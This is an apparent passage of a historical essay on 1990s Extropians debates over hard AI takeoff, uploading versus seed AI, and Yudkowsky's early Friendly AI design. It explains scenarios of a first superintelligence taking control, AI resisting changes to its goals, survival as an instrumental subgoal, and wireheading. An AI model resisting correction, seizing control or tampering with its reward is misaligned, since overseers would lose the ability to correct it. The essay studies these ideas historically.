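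Yudkowsky answered that nothing else had the same structure as a seed AI. Evolution had designed human brains without being redesigned by them, which he wrote as A improved by B, whereas a seed AI was C improved by C. Even so, he thought the historical record seemed to show more sudden leaps than Hanson allowed. He said that Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, had appeared suddenly on an evolutionary timescale, and he described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

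Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that people do improve themselves through culture, since they can decide what to teach their children. He said the sharp transitions in that history were changes in the rate of growth, not sudden jumps in level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold within a few years. He could believe that growth would speed up again, but thought this fell far short of "AI gods in a few weeks".

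Yudkowsky said that this missed his point. Evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had produced more culture and larger populations, but they had not made themselves smarter still. With a seed AI, the rate of progress would depend on the progress already made, which he wrote as $y' = P(y)$. The distinction is real, but an equation of this form can describe very different outcomes. If the rate is proportional to $y$, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to $y^2$, $y$ reaches infinity in a finite time. If it is proportional to $1/y$, because every advance makes the next one harder, growth keeps slowing. So feedback alone does not settle the dispute. Yudkowsky seems to have known this, since he said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a seed AI would not follow the equation, and that he offered it only to show why other people's analogies failed.

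The two men also disagreed about EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that came closer than most to what Yudkowsky wanted. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find useful ideas, and it could apply them to the heuristics themselves. Yudkowsky counted it among AI's few great successes. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big insights and would now have to collect vast numbers of small facts. Lenat had gone on to do this in a project called CYC. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky replied, adding that CYC had failed all its major goals. Even if he was right about CYC, EURISKO had not taken off, so the best available example of a program improving its own methods was evidence for an $r$ below 1. It was weak evidence about later programs, because Yudkowsky's theory was that any program that didn't understand its own architecture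 would stall.

### How fast, and how predictable?

Vinge joined the September discussion through messages that Hanson forwarded. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had reasoned that people solve problems much faster than natural selection because they can try out actions in their heads, and that machines able to run such simulations even faster would speed up progress again. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of neurons, while computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney suggested that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold. He thought there could be far more computing power than brainpower on Earth in a few decades, and that if computers had heuristics as good as people's, problem-solving might grow with computing power.

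Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. He calculated that if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, growing about 41 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but Hanson doubted that it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney also imagined ideas leaving the laboratories much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true, and that the rate of absorption was one of the limits on growth.

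Vinge was less committed to a hard takeoff than his critics or admirers assumed. He reduced his claim to two statements, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand than earlier advances. Although he called it foolish to give odds, he ranked the possible outcomes. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff in large networks of small, distributed processes, followed by no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into a global organism. Hanson conceded that his attempt to organise the discussion around Vinge had failed, and complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed but would not defend them.

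Finney had a good argument that posthuman minds need not be wholly unpredictable. People often said that humans would be to such minds as insects are to humans, but insects do predict people in the ways that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, and lice and cockroaches live very well off people. Humans might likewise foresee a few simple facts about superhuman minds, perhaps from the principles of selection that Hanson used for uploads. The comparison offers little reassurance, because insects acquired their responses through natural selection, over many generations in which large animals killed the ones that responded badly. In a hard takeoff, people would have no such period in which to learn.

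Damien Sullivan thought that superhuman intelligence had existed for some time, because companies used language, prices and contracts to combine many minds. They could build a Boeing 747, which no single person fully understood. He thought direct links between brains would transform what it was like to be an individual, but an economist might notice only a modest rise in output. Later readers can easily misattribute these posts to Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the Singularity. Broderick's only contribution to the surviving selection was a joke that less technological people express their awe of internet users by calling them geeks and nerds.

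Yudkowsky made by far the most definite predictions. He thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, such as a substantial fraction of the existing Internet, he thought the project might take ten years.

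He expected such speed partly because of hardware. The first seed AI might be so badly written that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to be barely conscious. If it then became as efficient as the brain, its old level of intelligence would need only 1 per cent of the machine, leaving the other 99 per cent for further improvement. He also described a slower case, in which human programmers wrote such efficient code that the AI reached human-level ability on a tenth of a brain's power. With little left to optimise and no extra hardware, it could stay at that level for years. He put the upper limit at ten years but gave no calculation for it.

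Yudkowsky described a mechanism for self-improvement but had no working example of it. Much of his case rested on an unfinished design, and he said that only people with technical knowledge could understand the valid reasons for his view. He also admitted that his theory had "advanced enough to disprove, but not to prove". Hanson had real examples of growth, but none involved a single system rewriting the whole of its own mind. His evidence justified doubt about a takeoff within weeks and put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky, but it could not show that such a takeoff was impossible. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a parody of the Bible in which the Singularity reveals itself to a mathematician, an economist and a "cognitive engineer", and each understands it in the terms of his own profession.

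Yudkowsky and Hanson argued again in 2008 about how fast an AI could improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down the returns it assumed on investment in intelligence and say which possible return curves history had already ruled out.

### Why the first system's goals seemed decisive

If AI improves gradually, people can study the early systems and correct the ones that behave badly. Competing systems of similar ability can also restrain one another. In a hard takeoff, the first program to pass the threshold might be far ahead of everyone else before its makers finished testing it. The outcome would then depend largely on that program's goals.

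The program might also keep its goals however much it changed in other ways. For example, a program whose goal is to prove theorems would reject a rewrite that changed its goal to composing music, because it would judge the rewrite by its current goal and predict that fewer theorems would be proved. Yudkowsky later argued that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to preserve their original motives, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth.

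For this conclusion to hold, $r$ has to be above 1, the rounds have to be short, the leading program has to stay ahead of its rivals, and its goals have to survive the rewriting. In Hanson's picture, thousands of firms and laboratories improve together, so no program stays ahead and no single program's goals decide very much. But anyone who took Yudkowsky's estimate of one hour to one year seriously had to get the goals right before switching the machine on. Yudkowsky did not yet propose to build in a concern for people. The 1998 contents list of *Coding a Transhuman AI* includes a section on "interim" goal systems and another, headed "The Prime Directive", with an instruction to programmers not to use Asimov Laws, the fixed rules that protect humans in Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

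## Why did the 1999 debate set uploading against AI?

If the first mind to pass Yudkowsky's threshold decides the future for everybody, it matters a great deal whether that mind begins as a person or as a program. Yudkowsky argued about this through much of 1999 with den Otter, a pseudonymous subscriber to the Extropians list. Both men expected a Power, the lists' word for a superintelligent being (from Vinge's fiction), within a few decades, and neither thought that people could control one. Den Otter wanted to become a Power himself, while Yudkowsky wanted to build one. They argued in the threads "Yudkowsky's AI (again)" in March, "IA vs. AI" in July and August, and "Uploads and betrayal" in November and December.

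### Den Otter's plan

Den Otter thought he had to be the first to become a Power, because whoever got there first would have everyone else at their mercy. In March he called any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat. He preferred no Singularity to one that produced such a Power, and said that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay it until he himself could transcend. He thought all libertarians would have to agree.

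Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, pointed out that somebody has to go first. He suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter answered that the most dangerous people would pass, that the rich and powerful would never submit to the test, and that even a kind person might become a murderous Power once the upgrade had altered his mind. Because he trusted nobody, he proposed that a group pool their money and abilities and all upload at the same moment, so that none of them had a head start.

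In July den Otter set this plan against Yudkowsky's. He wrote that creating a seed superintelligence and hoping for its benevolence was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Paul Hughes (1999) agreed in *IA vs. AI was*, the message that gave the July thread its name, and complained that he and den Otter seemed to be in a minority among people who worshipped Moravec and Minsky. (This is not the James Hughes who argued with Hanson.) They had more support than he thought. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, disagreed with den Otter about how superintelligences would behave, but he too preferred improving people to building independent minds. He wanted to become something better rather than be replaced by it.

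Den Otter's rough plan was to begin with animals of increasing complexity and then recruit human volunteers who did not grasp what uploading could do for them. He thought serious gamers would be eager to volunteer. After uploading, each member could run slow copies of himself, try out changes on them, and then delete the copies or merge with them. When Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind, den Otter said that their free will might be removed, and that the original would in any case be faster and in control of the test. He would not accept a method that destroyed the brain to scan it, because he thought the result would be a copy and he would be dead. This made his plan considerably harder than Hanson's version of uploading, in which researchers take the brain apart.

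### Four dates

Yudkowsky's main objection was about timing. On 23 July he wrote that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, and uploading in 2040, with ordinary people getting access to uploading in 2060. After each date he put the letters CRNS, which he did not spell out. They almost certainly stand for "current rate, no Singularity", meaning that the dates assume progress keeps its present pace and no superhuman mind speeds it up. That would explain why he gave dates as late as 2060 while expecting superhuman AI in 2020.

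He took den Otter to be promising a place for everybody, which meant waiting until 2060. Someone would have to prevent a war with nanotechnological weapons for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40 years, and keep dictators and the rest of the mailing list from uploading themselves for 20 years. He said he would believe this was possible when den Otter had ended all war and eliminated drug use.

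The date ranges he had given in March show more clearly why he treated AI and uploading differently. He expected "nanowar" before 2015, and in 2003 at the earliest. His realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and his most optimistic was 2006. He expected the first human Power in 2040, and in 2025 at the earliest. With luck, AI could therefore arrive before the war, but even the earliest upload would come ten years after 2015, by which time he expected the war to have happened.

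Yudkowsky favoured AI because he expected it to arrive before uploading, and he did not claim that it was safe. On 1 August he described his method, which was to project what would happen without his intervention, find the most probable desirable future, and push as hard as possible towards it. He expected nanowar first, then AI, then uploading. AI was the first of these that he wanted, so he tried to bring it forward. He said that if uploading had come before AI, he would have been "a big uploading fan" and treated AI as a toy.

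The argument depends on nanotechnology being extremely dangerous, and later the same evening Yudkowsky explained why he thought it was. He argued that nuclear weapons had not destroyed the world because only two countries had enough of them to do so, each could see the other's arsenal growing and answer an attack with a roughly equal one, and bombs do not copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could go from a single working device to a complete arsenal within hours. Many people would be able to do this, with no balance of power between them, and whoever struck first would have little to fear. Yudkowsky called a nanotechnology war nearly inevitable given enough time, and thought it could wipe out all multicellular life. He worried about nuclear war mainly because it would destroy the world's computer networks, which AI needed and which would be harder to rebuild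 than a nanotechnology laboratory.

Yudkowsky had another reason, not tied to particular years, for thinking AI would come before uploading. Den Otter's plan required a computer that could run thousands of people at once and upgrade them in step. Yudkowsky wrote that by the time anyone could do that in secret, the idle home computers that volunteers already pooled over the internet would be powerful enough to produce a superintelligence by very crude methods. He joked that Lenat could just rerun EURISKO, and that even spreadsheet programs would transcend. The joke depends on the assumption, which Hanson rejected, that enough computing power makes up for not knowing how to write a mind.

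### Den Otter's corrections

Den Otter answered the next day that Yudkowsky had subtracted from the wrong date. He expected the Singularity to follow immediately after the first wave of uploads, so the group had to hold out until 2040, not 2060. That meant preventing nanowar for 25 years and holding back AI for 20, which he thought very hard but feasible. He also noticed that Yudkowsky's own list left five years between nanotechnology and AI. If nanotechnology was as deadly as Yudkowsky believed, that was plenty of time for it to destroy civilisation before any AI arrived.

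The corrections follow from the dates, but the first one means that a group uploading in 2040 leaves out everybody who could not afford it until 2060. Den Otter accepted this and advised anyone serious about survival to get rich. He also refused uploading that destroyed the brain, and Yudkowsky believed that his 2040 date was for that kind. Yudkowsky said the gentle, reversible procedure den Otter wanted belonged with the "uploading kiosks at the local supermarket" of 2060.

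Den Otter also argued that people could survive a nanotechnology disaster but not an AI disaster. They could hide from tiny machines, fight them, or use the same technology to leave the planet. A superhuman mind would find new ways through any defence, so people would have little or no chance to try again after a mistake with AI. He later suggested surrounding a base with molten rock, or with inactive machines made to look like the enemy's, and waiting in a bunker in Australia until a spaceship was ready. Some of these ideas are silly, but the general point is good. If a mistake with one technology kills many people and a mistake with another kills everyone, a person who cares about humanity's survival should accept a higher risk of the first.

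Yudkowsky denied that there was any such difference. He thought vaporising the Earth was little different from toasting it to charcoal, and that the one relevant distinction was that "an AI can have a conscience". In March he had described the choice as one between a Power, which might decide to spare people, and ravenous "goo", self-copying machines that consume whatever they touch and make no decisions. This answers den Otter only if the goo would kill everyone. Neither man had any evidence about that, because nobody had built such machines.

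The weakest of Yudkowsky's dates was the one for uploading. He said he took it from Merkle's report on scanning the brain, which he summarised as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". In August den Otter checked the report and did not find that statement. Merkle's range ended in 2009, even without nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology in 2015 and nearly everything Drexler had described within a year after that, so den Otter asked why uploading should take another 25 years, or 45 for ordinary people. Den Otter expected uploading in about 2020, the same time as AI, and asked whether progress would slow down in the next century.

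Den Otter was right about this. CRNS excludes a speed-up by superhuman minds, but nanotechnology was already on the list, and extropians expected it to help with scanning brains. Merkle's wiring diagram would have left much of the work of uploading undone, so a later date than Merkle's was reasonable, but Yudkowsky gave no calculation that led to 2040. He could have made a better argument, that nanotech weapons would come before brain scanners because taking matter apart is easier than recording a living brain. In March 2000 he said something close to this, that nanotechnology able to communicate with neurons is considerably more advanced than nanotechnology fit for war. That puts uploading after nanowar whatever the dates are, but it doesn't establish that AI comes before uploading. He needed his claim about computing power to show that.

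### The choice in numbers

Both men gave probabilities, but they did not combine them all, so the arithmetic here is the writer's. Suppose that AI arrives before a nanotechnological disaster with probability $s$, and that it then treats people well with probability $b$. The chance of a good outcome through AI is

$$s \times b.$$

Yudkowsky wrote in August that his chance of getting AI finished before nanotechnology was "dropping into the 30s" per cent, so $s$ is about 0.35. He said that flipping a coin would be as good as asking him whether superintelligences would be benevolent. On some days he put the chance at 10 per cent and on others at 70, so he settled on 50. This gives 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5 per cent, which fits his statement in March that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance and probably less. For den Otter's plan he gave 1 per cent, his "extremely optimistic" estimate of den Otter's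 chance of being among the first six people to upload.

On these figures, AI is more than seventeen times as likely to succeed. Yudkowsky claimed a factor of ten because he compared the 1 per cent for uploading with his most pessimistic estimate of AI's benevolence, 10 per cent. But he left out the risk that AI would come too late. Including that risk lowers AI's chance in the pessimistic case to 3.5 per cent, and the factor to three and a half.

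Den Otter disputed the 1 per cent and said that the group could have 600 members, or 6,000, instead of six. He thought that his plan gave everybody a better than 10 per cent chance of survival, and those who took part up to 50 per cent. In November, according to a message that Yudkowsky answered in another thread, den Otter was also "pretty sure" that a fully rational AI would kill everyone, with a probability of "99.something" per cent. The table combines these estimates, with $s$ held at 35 per cent and den Otter's estimate of the chance of a benevolent AI rounded up to 1 per cent.

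| Estimates used | AI is benevolent | Good outcome through AI | Good outcome through uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's for both | 50% | 17.5% | 1% |
| Yudkowsky's for both, pessimistic about AI | 10% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Yudkowsky's for AI, den Otter's for uploading (everybody) | 50% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Yudkowsky's for AI, den Otter's for uploading (group members) | 50% | 17.5% | 50% |
| Den Otter's for AI, Yudkowsky's for uploading | 1% | 0.35% | 1% |

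If uploading has a 1 per cent chance of success, AI remains the better choice until the probability of benevolence falls below about 3 per cent. If the probability of benevolence stays at 50 per cent, uploading needs a 17.5 per cent chance to match AI. The race against nanotechnology matters much less than the length of the argument about it suggests. With Yudkowsky's other figures unchanged, $s$ could fall from 35 per cent to just over 2 per cent and AI would still be the better choice.

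The third and fourth rows show that the two men could have agreed on every probability and still chosen differently. A stranger to the project would do better with AI (unless "better than 10 per cent" meant 18 or more), while a member would do much better with uploading. Den Otter was calculating for the members. Yudkowsky tried to calculate for everyone, and sometimes gave the people then alive almost no weight. When den Otter said that a decade's delay was worth having if death was likely, Yudkowsky worked out that humanity had already lived about five trillion person-years and that six billion people would add roughly 1 per cent to that in ten years, which he called a minor fluctuation. Den Otter replied that ten years matter to the person who gets to live them.

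The formula $s \times b$ is too harsh on late AI, because it treats every world in which nanotechnology comes first as lost. Den Otter thought that people could live through it. Let $u$ be the chance of a good outcome through uploading, and suppose that a failed attempt at AI leaves that chance as it was. Trying AI first then gives

$$s\,b + (1-s)\,u,$$

which is greater than $u$ exactly when $b$ is greater than $u$. The value of $s$ affects how much one gains by trying AI but not whether to try it. Yudkowsky's direct comparison of 10 per cent with 1 per cent would then pick the right side after all. A group member who gave both AI and uploading 50 per cent would have no reason to prefer either.

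So den Otter needed either great confidence that AI would kill everyone or a high opinion of his own plan, and he had both. Yudkowsky answered den Otter's 99 per cent by asking whether someone 70 per cent sure or someone 99 per cent sure was more likely to be totally wrong about a controversial question without direct evidence. This was a fair warning, but Yudkowsky's own 50 per cent did not rest on evidence about AI either, and he said so.

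### Would a superintelligence be selfish?

Den Otter's pessimism came from a theory about rational minds. He argued that people cooperate because evolution made them weak and dependent on each other, and that a mind able to rewrite itself would drop altruism, honour and affection as handicaps. To such a mind, humans would be slow and messy, and they might produce rivals. In response, More objected that by this reasoning adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competition. He said he would welcome Africa's rise because it would add to everyone's ideas and goods, and he saw no reason superintelligences couldn't gain from trading with uploads in the same way. Den Otter replied that a mind able to add to itself at will would not need trading partners. Peers would bring it no benefit, would use up resources and might have hostile goals, so a rational mind would limit their number.

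This reply to More is reasonable, but it creates a problem for den Otter's own plan. If superintelligences try to limit their competitors, the members of his group would try to limit one another as soon as they had uploaded. Yudkowsky had predicted in March that a race with only one winner would become a "snake-pit" in which everyone sabotaged everyone else. Den Otter expected the new Powers to compromise, presumably because none of them could easily defeat an equal. But compromise would work only while they stayed equal, and he conceded that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself".

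Yudkowsky accepted that a Power would not need company and that it would lose love, honour and the other emotions behind human cooperation, but he did not accept that it would be selfish. "Altruism is the default state of intelligence," he wrote in July, and selfishness takes extra work. By altruism he meant doing what is right, not being kind to others. A selfish mind has to single itself out in its picture of the world and give itself special weight. Yudkowsky thought this was an unnecessary complication that a rational mind would discard.

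Even if Yudkowsky was right, people might not benefit. A mind with no special regard for itself might have none for humans either, and might find that what is right does not include them. Yudkowsky recognised this, so he could believe that altruism was the default and still put the chance of benevolence at only 50 per cent. He also could not find a theory of the Powers' motives that fitted an apparently empty universe. If Powers wanted resources, those of some older civilisation should have consumed the Earth already, and if they were helpful, they should have sent robots to help. Den Otter suggested that humans might simply have come first.

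Two ideas that later became standard in AI safety came up while den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about selfishness. Den Otter said that survival is the precondition of everything else, and he added the pursuit of knowledge and a growing sphere of influence as goals that any sensible mind would adopt. Yudkowsky restated the claim formally as "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G" and rejected it, because somebody whose goal was to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die for it. He said den Otter had shown that survival is an interim subgoal of *most* goals, but not that it is a subgoal of all of them, let alone an end in itself. Researchers now call the corrected version instrumental convergence, and many arguments that an AI might resist being switched off start from it. Yudkowsky drew a more relaxed conclusion, that a mind that wants power only as a means can be just as satisfied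 if another mind with the same goal has it. He applied this to himself and said that if AIs could pursue his goals without him, his own survival no longer served any purpose.

The other idea concerned pleasure. Den Otter thought that since all goals are arbitrary, the most logical one was to seek the greatest pleasure. Yudkowsky replied that happiness is a signal that a mind has achieved its goals. Anyone who makes the signal the goal needs a further measure of how happy he is, and an AI might then devote itself to increasing that measure, "so it thinks it's infinitely happy when actually it's not". He called this the wireheading paradox, after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. Researchers still use "wireheading" for AI systems that tamper with their own reward. Den Otter was not worried, because he held that if he thought he was happy, he was happy.

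In 1999, in contrast to his later work, Yudkowsky had "openly declared" that his first allegiance was not to humanity. He said it was not his job to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, since the first superintelligences would know better than he did. He would have acted against Moravec if Moravec had tried to program human extinction into an AI, but equally against anyone who insisted on human survival at all costs. His allegiance was to whatever was right, though he admitted that he had no idea what that was. In March he had said that if Powers (superintelligences) kept humanity running on a tiny share of their resources, he would kill himself to free up his part.

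Yudkowsky wrote that in 1996 he had been certain that the Singularity was absolutely good and that the Powers would be nice to people. By 1999 he thought only that, if an absolute good existed, the Singularity was probably the best way to serve it. In 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, which describes his 1996 position better than the coin-flip of 1999.

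### Outsiders' doubts

Some subscribers thought the argument had lost contact with reality. Lyle Burkhead told both men in March that they were at least as far gone as the Scientologists. He also quoted a more useful complaint by Anders Sandberg, who wanted people to check their ideas about Powers against how technology actually develops. Sandberg said that technology doesn't necessarily jump, that economics always plays a part, and that if one person knows something, others probably know it too or soon will. This was close to Hanson's view, and it makes the question of whether uploading or AI came first much less urgent.

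Yudkowsky agreed with Burkhead about den Otter's proposal to escape to Mars, which he called "fantasyland". To Burkhead's other points, he answered that nothing protects humanity from its own mistakes. He asked why, if there was obviously a 1 per cent chance of the Earth being destroyed, the chance couldn't be 10, 70 or 95 per cent. This answers people who dismiss catastrophe because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1 per cent and 95, and Yudkowsky's plan depended on the chance being high.

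Charlie Stross, a British writer later well known for science fiction, joined "Uploads and betrayal" at the end of November. He first raised the old doubt about how much a single neuron computes. Nobody yet knew how the brain stores long-term memory, and if important processing happens in the protein skeleton inside the cell, the usual estimates of the brain's computing power might be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. Uploading would then be far harder than either man assumed, and a superintelligence on a given computer would be less intelligent relative to people by the same factor.

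The uploading part of this objection weakens den Otter's case more than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky already expected uploading to come last. The other part applies to a designed AI only if intelligence needs whatever the neurons are doing, and a program might reach the same abilities with much less computation than a brain uses. But Yudkowsky often measured computing power in brain equivalents, so an error of that size would also throw off his predicted date for AI.

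Stross also doubted that Powers would have any immediate reason to harm people who had not uploaded, and he called the fear "paranoia". If Moravec's figures were right, there would be plenty of material for computing until the Powers had grown far beyond anything a human mind could use. Converting the solar system would take time, so he expected that some time, perhaps many years, would pass before competition for resources affected ordinary humans.

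His point about resources is sound, because even a mind that thinks very quickly would still have to move planets' worth of matter. But den Otter mainly feared that a Power would remove humans because they might create rivals, and it would have that motive from the first day. The interval would also feel longer to the Power than to humans. The next day Eugen Leitl, answering a subscriber who expected life to go on much as before, described a new player running a thousand to a million times faster than people. Such a mind would experience one calendar year as a thousand to a million years.

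In December Stross raised a danger of uploading that did not depend on superintelligence. If engineers could upload a mind without destroying the brain, they could presumably also inspect it, and later adjust it. He pointed to the camera networks in Britain, and to a government proposal to lock up people with dangerous personality disorders before they had committed a crime. A state with access to people's minds could make its citizens content with whatever it did to them. The worry was not far-fetched, since den Otter had proposed removing the free will of his own test copies.

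### A mind one can read

Yudkowsky also preferred AI for a reason that did not depend on his dates being right. In March he wrote that if he had to protect someone's interests, he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code. He said he knew how motivation works in humans and how it would work in Elisson, the AI he was designing, and that he trusted Elisson more than himself. In July he added that human minds are messy and did not evolve to tolerate changes to their architecture, so someone who started rewriting his own brain would run a far higher risk of destructive insanity than a program built to rewrite itself.

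Yudkowsky suspected that mature Powers might reach the same conclusions whatever they had started as, but he worried about a newly enhanced mind "running amuck" before it got that far. He thought this risk was the main consideration in choosing between a human and an AI as the first Power.

Den Otter replied that an AI begins as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. He warned that a bug in the original code might grow or mutate as the program rewrote itself, that the military might build an AI first, or that somebody might insert a virus. In December he added that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in source code, and that "once again it would all come down to trust".

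That is only partly true. Yudkowsky wanted his project to be open source, so other programmers could read the code instead of relying on his word. Nobody could inspect an upload this way, because its makers would have copied it without understanding it, and its motives would be as hidden as the original's. But people have long experience of judging each other, and they had none of judging AIs. Elisson also did not exist, so Yudkowsky was comparing the known faults of human beings with the virtues of a program he had not written.

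Yudkowsky's own theory also limited what an inspection could show. He had told den Otter that the goals programmers give an AI at the start are "both unnecessary and unstable", since a growing mind would replace them with better ones. Someone could then read every line of the seed and still not know what the finished Power would want. This is presumably why Yudkowsky, who trusted Elisson more than himself, gave benevolence no better than even odds. Reading the code could at most reassure him about the early stage, and only if people had written the AI's motives in a form they could understand. A large neural network learns its behaviour from data, and no one can simply read its aims off the millions or billions of numbers inside it.

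The two men came closest to agreement on this question. Yudkowsky offered to put den Otter's group through the uploading machinery himself, start them all at once and walk away. If they did not trust him, he could write an AI to do it. Den Otter still suspected hidden code, but he liked the idea of a specialised AI for uploading people. He called it an elegant compromise that would give Yudkowsky his Singularity and those who wanted it "their shot at godhood".

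The following March, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, turned the offer into a general proposal. He argued that if a human could be trusted to supervise a simultaneous upload, somebody could build an AI to do the same job. His "Sysop Mind" (from "system operator") would let den Otter upload and upgrade while preventing him from harming anyone else. To do so, it would have to stay more intelligent than he was, and it would probably let him act on the outside world only through itself. Den Otter accepted Yudkowsky's list of their remaining disagreements, which included whether the members' distrust of one another would force them to adopt a Sysop anyway. Yudkowsky thought it would, because each upgrade would help a member make the next, so the members could not all upgrade at the same pace. The first to pull ahead would immediately write a Sysop of his own before anybody else could,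 and the uploading plan would also end with a designed AI in charge.

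## Why did Yudkowsky turn from hastening AI to designing its goals?

In 1999 Yudkowsky saw little point in choosing an AI's goals carefully, because he expected a growing mind to replace them with better ones. In June 2001 he published nearly 280 pages on how to choose an AI's goals and build them in. By then he had decided that even a mind able to discover what is right needs a starting point, which its programmers have to supply.

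The surviving documents do not give an exact date for this change. The Sysop that Yudkowsky proposed to den Otter in March 2000 would have protected people from one another, so by then he cared how the first Power would treat them. But he offered the Sysop as a compromise, and it doesn't show that his views on morality had changed. The clearest evidence is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), where he wrote that he had spent "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality, a standard of right and wrong that exists whatever anybody wants. If such a morality existed, a superintelligence could find it without the programmers' opinions. If it didn't, he thought nothing was lost, because he had discarded every other reason for preferring one future to another.

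Yudkowsky gave up this position when he realised that a mind might need some "seed content" before it could recognise an objective morality. He could then also accept that there might be no objective morality, and ask what would be worth wanting if there were none. By this account, a philosophical argument changed his mind, rather than den Otter's warnings or any new evidence about machines.

### One goal, and everything else as a means

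Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to benefit people and not harm them, even after it became far more intelligent than they were. He ruled out any design that depended on the AI staying stupid or believing something false. He also told designers to assume they could not restrain the AI by force.

In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, the one thing the AI pursues for its own sake. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI pursues only while it predicts that the subgoal will lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky thought it was always a mistake to make self-improvement a second supergoal, even to get a young AI to concentrate on improving itself. Programmers want a more capable AI because it could do people more good later, so he thought they should give the AI that reason along with the instruction. The AI would then stop improving itself if doing so no longer helped anyone, whereas an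 AI with two supergoals would carry on.

Friendliness therefore doesn't have to overrule the AI's other wishes, the way Asimov's laws overrule a robot's. A dieter needs a rule against biscuits because he wants to eat them. Yudkowsky's AI would have no desire to do harm, so a rule would only give it information about which actions are harmful.

The links between goals are predictions, and they have exceptions. An AI might be 98 per cent confident that carrying out a user's request is Friendly, so it could still discover that carrying out some requests is not. Yudkowsky's example was a request from Saddam Hussein.

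### Why an AI might refuse correction

Mistakes about an AI's subgoals are easy to fix, because correcting them helps it achieve its supergoals. Mistakes about supergoals are much harder to fix, because an AI that is certain of its supergoals will judge any change to them by those same goals and resist it. A theorem-proving program, for example, would resist being rewritten to compose music. AI safety researchers now call an AI that would accept such a change "corrigible".

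Yudkowsky's answer was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. It would treat Friendliness as something outside itself, and its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis that might be wrong or incomplete. He called this external reference semantics and compared three ways an AI might think of its task:

- It could aim at whatever its concept of Friendliness contains. It could then rewrite the concept to mean something easy and count itself successful.
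- It could aim at a fixed description. It would have no reason to cheat in this way, but it would defend the description against its own programmers.
- It could aim at the thing the description is about. It would then have a reason to welcome a better description.

If the AI is 90 per cent sure that its description of Friendliness is right, and 90 per cent sure that a plan fits the description, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI does not know what the description leaves out, but it can predict that if it stops listening to the programmers, it will never find out. It asks them because, Yudkowsky supposed, asking gives it a 90 per cent chance of settling on the right goal, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

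### How much a programmer's word counts

In this design, the AI treats an instruction as evidence about what is Friendly and weighs it by the rules of probability. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts by assigning a 90 per cent probability that some action is Friendly. It considers 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by whether the action is Friendly and what the programmers say about it.

| | They approve | They object | They say nothing |
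|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is not Friendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that it is Friendly, given what they say | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A single objection from the programmers lowers the AI's confidence in an action from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The drop is this large because the programmers almost never object to a good action, not because they catch every bad one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers, and he was not sure that an AI should use exact probabilities at all.

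He also saw a circularity, because the AI learns mostly from its programmers that they are reliable. But it can check their claims. If they claim 99 per cent confidence in a hundred statements and only 95 are true, it will start to treat their "99" as 95, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. If the AI later decides there is a 0.2 per cent chance that they have vastly overstated all their claims, nothing they say can make it more than 99.8 per cent sure that a claim is true. A deliberate lie could do far more damage, since people who lie about a goal may also lie about the methods for checking it.

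### A mistaken instruction

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs a city's traffic. Its programmers give it a separate instruction for each vehicle rather than a general rule. They tell it to get each one to its destination at 40 miles per hour, but when they reach vehicle 4,145, somebody types 39.

The figures in this example are the writer's. Suppose the AI expects one vehicle in 10,000 to be a genuine exception that should go at 39. The programmer enters an exception correctly 99 per cent of the time, and types 39 by accident for one ordinary vehicle in 1,000. Among ten million vehicles there will be 1,000 exceptions, 990 of which she enters as 39. There will also be 9,999 ordinary vehicles that she enters as 39 by mistake. The chance that this 39 is right is therefore

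$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}999} \approx 9\%.$$

The AI suspects a slip and asks. If she types 39 again, and her slips are independent, the chance that she means it rises to 99 per cent and the AI obeys. An AI that expected one exception in every hundred vehicles would have been 91 per cent sure the first time that she meant 39. The more regular an AI expects its goals to be, the more readily it questions an instruction that departs from the pattern.

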